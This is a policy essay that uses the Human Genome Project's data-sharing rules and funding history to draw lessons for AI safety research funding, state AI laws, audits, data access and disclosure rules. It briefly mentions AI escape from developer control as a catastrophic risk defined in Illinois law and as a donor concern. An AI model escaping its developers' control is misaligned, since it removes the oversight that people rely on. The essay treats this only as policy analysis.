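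Germany was the hardest case. Its research ministry had promised a group of drug and chemical companies three months' early access to data from the national programme. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes warned that Germany could not keep this arrangement and remain part of the project. A leading German scientist threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had ended the companies' early access to data from its human sequencing laboratories.

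The rule had limits. The Bayh-Dole Act prevented the NIH from banning patents, so the agency declared raw sequences unsuitable for patenting and monitored its grantees, who seem to have complied. Centres often fell short of daily release, and in 1997 some still released data only every three months, although this was faster than the old rule required.

Much of the burden fell on sequencing laboratories, which gave up the chance to analyze their own data first. Inventors outside the United States also lost more than Americans, because American law allowed a year after publication to apply for a patent, while many other countries allowed no time.

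Some commercial money supported open research. The drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to produce gene fragments and release them publicly within 48 hours, because it feared that other firms' broad patents would obstruct its own research. Merck expected to profit from drugs, so it benefited from keeping this earlier stage of research open to everyone.

The genome funders could set terms because they paid for nearly all the work. The NIH had less power over DuPont and had to negotiate with it over its engineered mice. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a government that wanted a Bermuda rule for AI would need something else to offer or withhold, such as public contracts or computing power.

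### Paying for studies that nobody will buy

The genome project also set aside 3 percent of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social questions it raised, such as genetic discrimination, and increased the share to 5 percent in 1992. On the planned budget of about $200 million a year, that was an increase from $6 million to $10 million.

Reserving a fixed share of the field's funding for questions without a market makes research on them grow with the field, which matters if every new technique brings new dangers. It does not guarantee useful results, and grant-makers could use the money while avoiding questions whose answers might embarrass someone.

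Without adjusting for inflation, Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research distributes about as much each year as the genome project's ethics programme did three decades ago. Companies provide both this money and OpenAI's contribution to the UK AI Security Institute's fund, so neither shows what governments and charities would fund on their own.

A government institute can run the same test on several companies' models and publish an unflattering comparison, which a company has little reason to do. It can also study harm to people who never use the product without losing sales. But it may need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and its budget depends on politicians. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government has recently been cutting or ending support for research on social media, especially on misinformation.

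The longest cancer trials, which public funders paid for almost alone, are still the best evidence that public money supports research the market doesn't. Taxpayers pay for this research, and researchers in other fields may lose some funding to it. Many molecular biologists, for example, feared that the genome project would take money from smaller laboratories.

Critics of philanthropy object that a few rich donors can steer a field as effectively as customers can. The genome project gives them some support. In the early 1990s the Wellcome Trust, which had nothing to sell, refused to pay for sequencing the worm's DNA because it had no obvious medical use. Britain's Medical Research Council paid instead, and the worm laboratories' habit of sharing became the rule for sequencing the human genome, the Trust's most famous project.

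The Bermuda Principles were enforceable because funding was concentrated, but the same funders could have enforced a bad rule just as well. Olson complained that people were being "rail-roaded" into treating a technical question as a moral one.

Having several donors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three donors each overlook 30 percent of important hazards. All three will miss only about 3 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but they may all miss nearly the same 30 percent if they share advisers and beliefs. Companies that sell similar products overlook the same harms to outsiders. A donor who worries only about AI escaping human control would fill some of the gaps that companies leave but, like the companies, would probably neglect lonely teenagers.

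It also helps to separate the people who pay from those who choose the projects. A company's contribution to a public fund is less likely to bias research if the company has no say over the grants. Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that the fund should also ignore company-sponsored work when judging applicants.

### What the state AI laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the developers of the most advanced AI models. California's governor signed one of these, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are that certain developers publish a framework for managing serious risks, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature called this a "very light-touch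 approach" based on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers above the same revenue threshold must hire an independent auditor for annual audits starting in 2028. The penalty for repeated violations is up to $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models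 in all three states.

These AI laws require reports and, in Illinois, audits, but not research. A company could comply without hiring another safety researcher or starting a study of a neglected hazard. A duty to assess catastrophic risk may lead a company to do some research to include in the assessment. But Cambridge's gene-splicing rules improved safety practice more than they advanced safety research, and the AI laws may well do the same.

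*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own framework. A company that promises to test for ten hazards but tests for eight has broken its promise, while one that promises three and tests for three has kept it, despite testing for fewer. Companies have already weakened their promises to pause, and these audits give them another reason to promise little. The developer also pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again.

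The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model's escape from its developer's control. This definition excludes emotional dependence on chatbots and the gradual loss of skills, even if they affect millions of people. The first audits are more than a year away, so it is too early to judge whether the laws work.

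### Access to data, and a test for secrecy

Researchers outside the companies could study some of the neglected harms if they had the data. Most social media platforms once let academics collect data fairly freely, but they began restricting it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' personal information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

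The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for compulsory access to data, but it is still unclear whether it will work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure "clean rooms", like those for US census data, where researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking copies away. Independent boards would decide who may enter. Some risk to users' privacy would remain, and somebody would have to pay for the facilities.

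A rule on access would need to specify which data companies must share. In one current project, Meta gives four laboratories data about its teenage users but not the posts those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent of what other teenagers saw. The four laboratories could not have discovered this without the posts. Similarly, researchers could tell from a count of someone's messages to a chatbot that the person used it heavily, but not whether the chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

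Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose requiring companies to release internal research after a set time. They recognise that this might discourage companies from doing the research, and suggest that companies could at least disclose which experiments they have run.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure for AI safety research:

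| Level | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|
| L0 | Code, evaluation methods and overall results, plus data where the law allows |
| L1 | The same material without dangerous details, and a recorded reason for leaving them out |
| L2 | Sensitive material, but only for approved outsiders who repeat or attack the work |
| L3 | The existence of the work and the reason for delay now, with the material to follow once the risk falls |

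A committee would have to explain who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or restricted access could reduce it. It would also set a date or condition for reconsidering its decision. The members would sign a public record of it, and anyone who challenged the decision could get a second review, with at least half the committee replaced.

This would help outsiders tell protective secrecy from commercial secrecy, since a company would struggle to justify hiding a poor test result. But Navaie also intends the ladder to protect trade secrets, and the committee's questions are all about misuse, so the committee has no test for whether a commercial reason justifies secrecy. The scheme would also take up researchers' and reviewers' time, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

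### Keeping researchers out of companies

Grants and reserved budgets address money, one of the four channels through which commerce affects research. The Bermuda Principles and rules on data access limit what owners can do with their property. Registration, the state laws and the disclosure ladder change the standards that researchers and companies must meet.

The movement of people into companies gets the least attention. The state laws protect employees who report dangers but do not give researchers anywhere else to work. California's law also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might let more researchers study large models outside companies. According to CalMatters, even the planning goes ahead only if legislators fund it.

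The genome project nearly lost Sulston and Waterston, its most committed advocates of data sharing, in the early 1990s, when the American entrepreneur Frederick Bourke offered them private backing to sequence the human genome. James Watson, who then led the NIH's part of the project, urged the Wellcome Trust to step in. The Trust and the Medical Research Council jointly funded a new laboratory, the Sanger Centre, and Sulston's entire operation moved there from 1993. In 1996 he wrote the first draft of the Bermuda Principles on data sharing. A public or charitable funder making a comparable offer to AI safety researchers would have to provide salaries and computing power for years.
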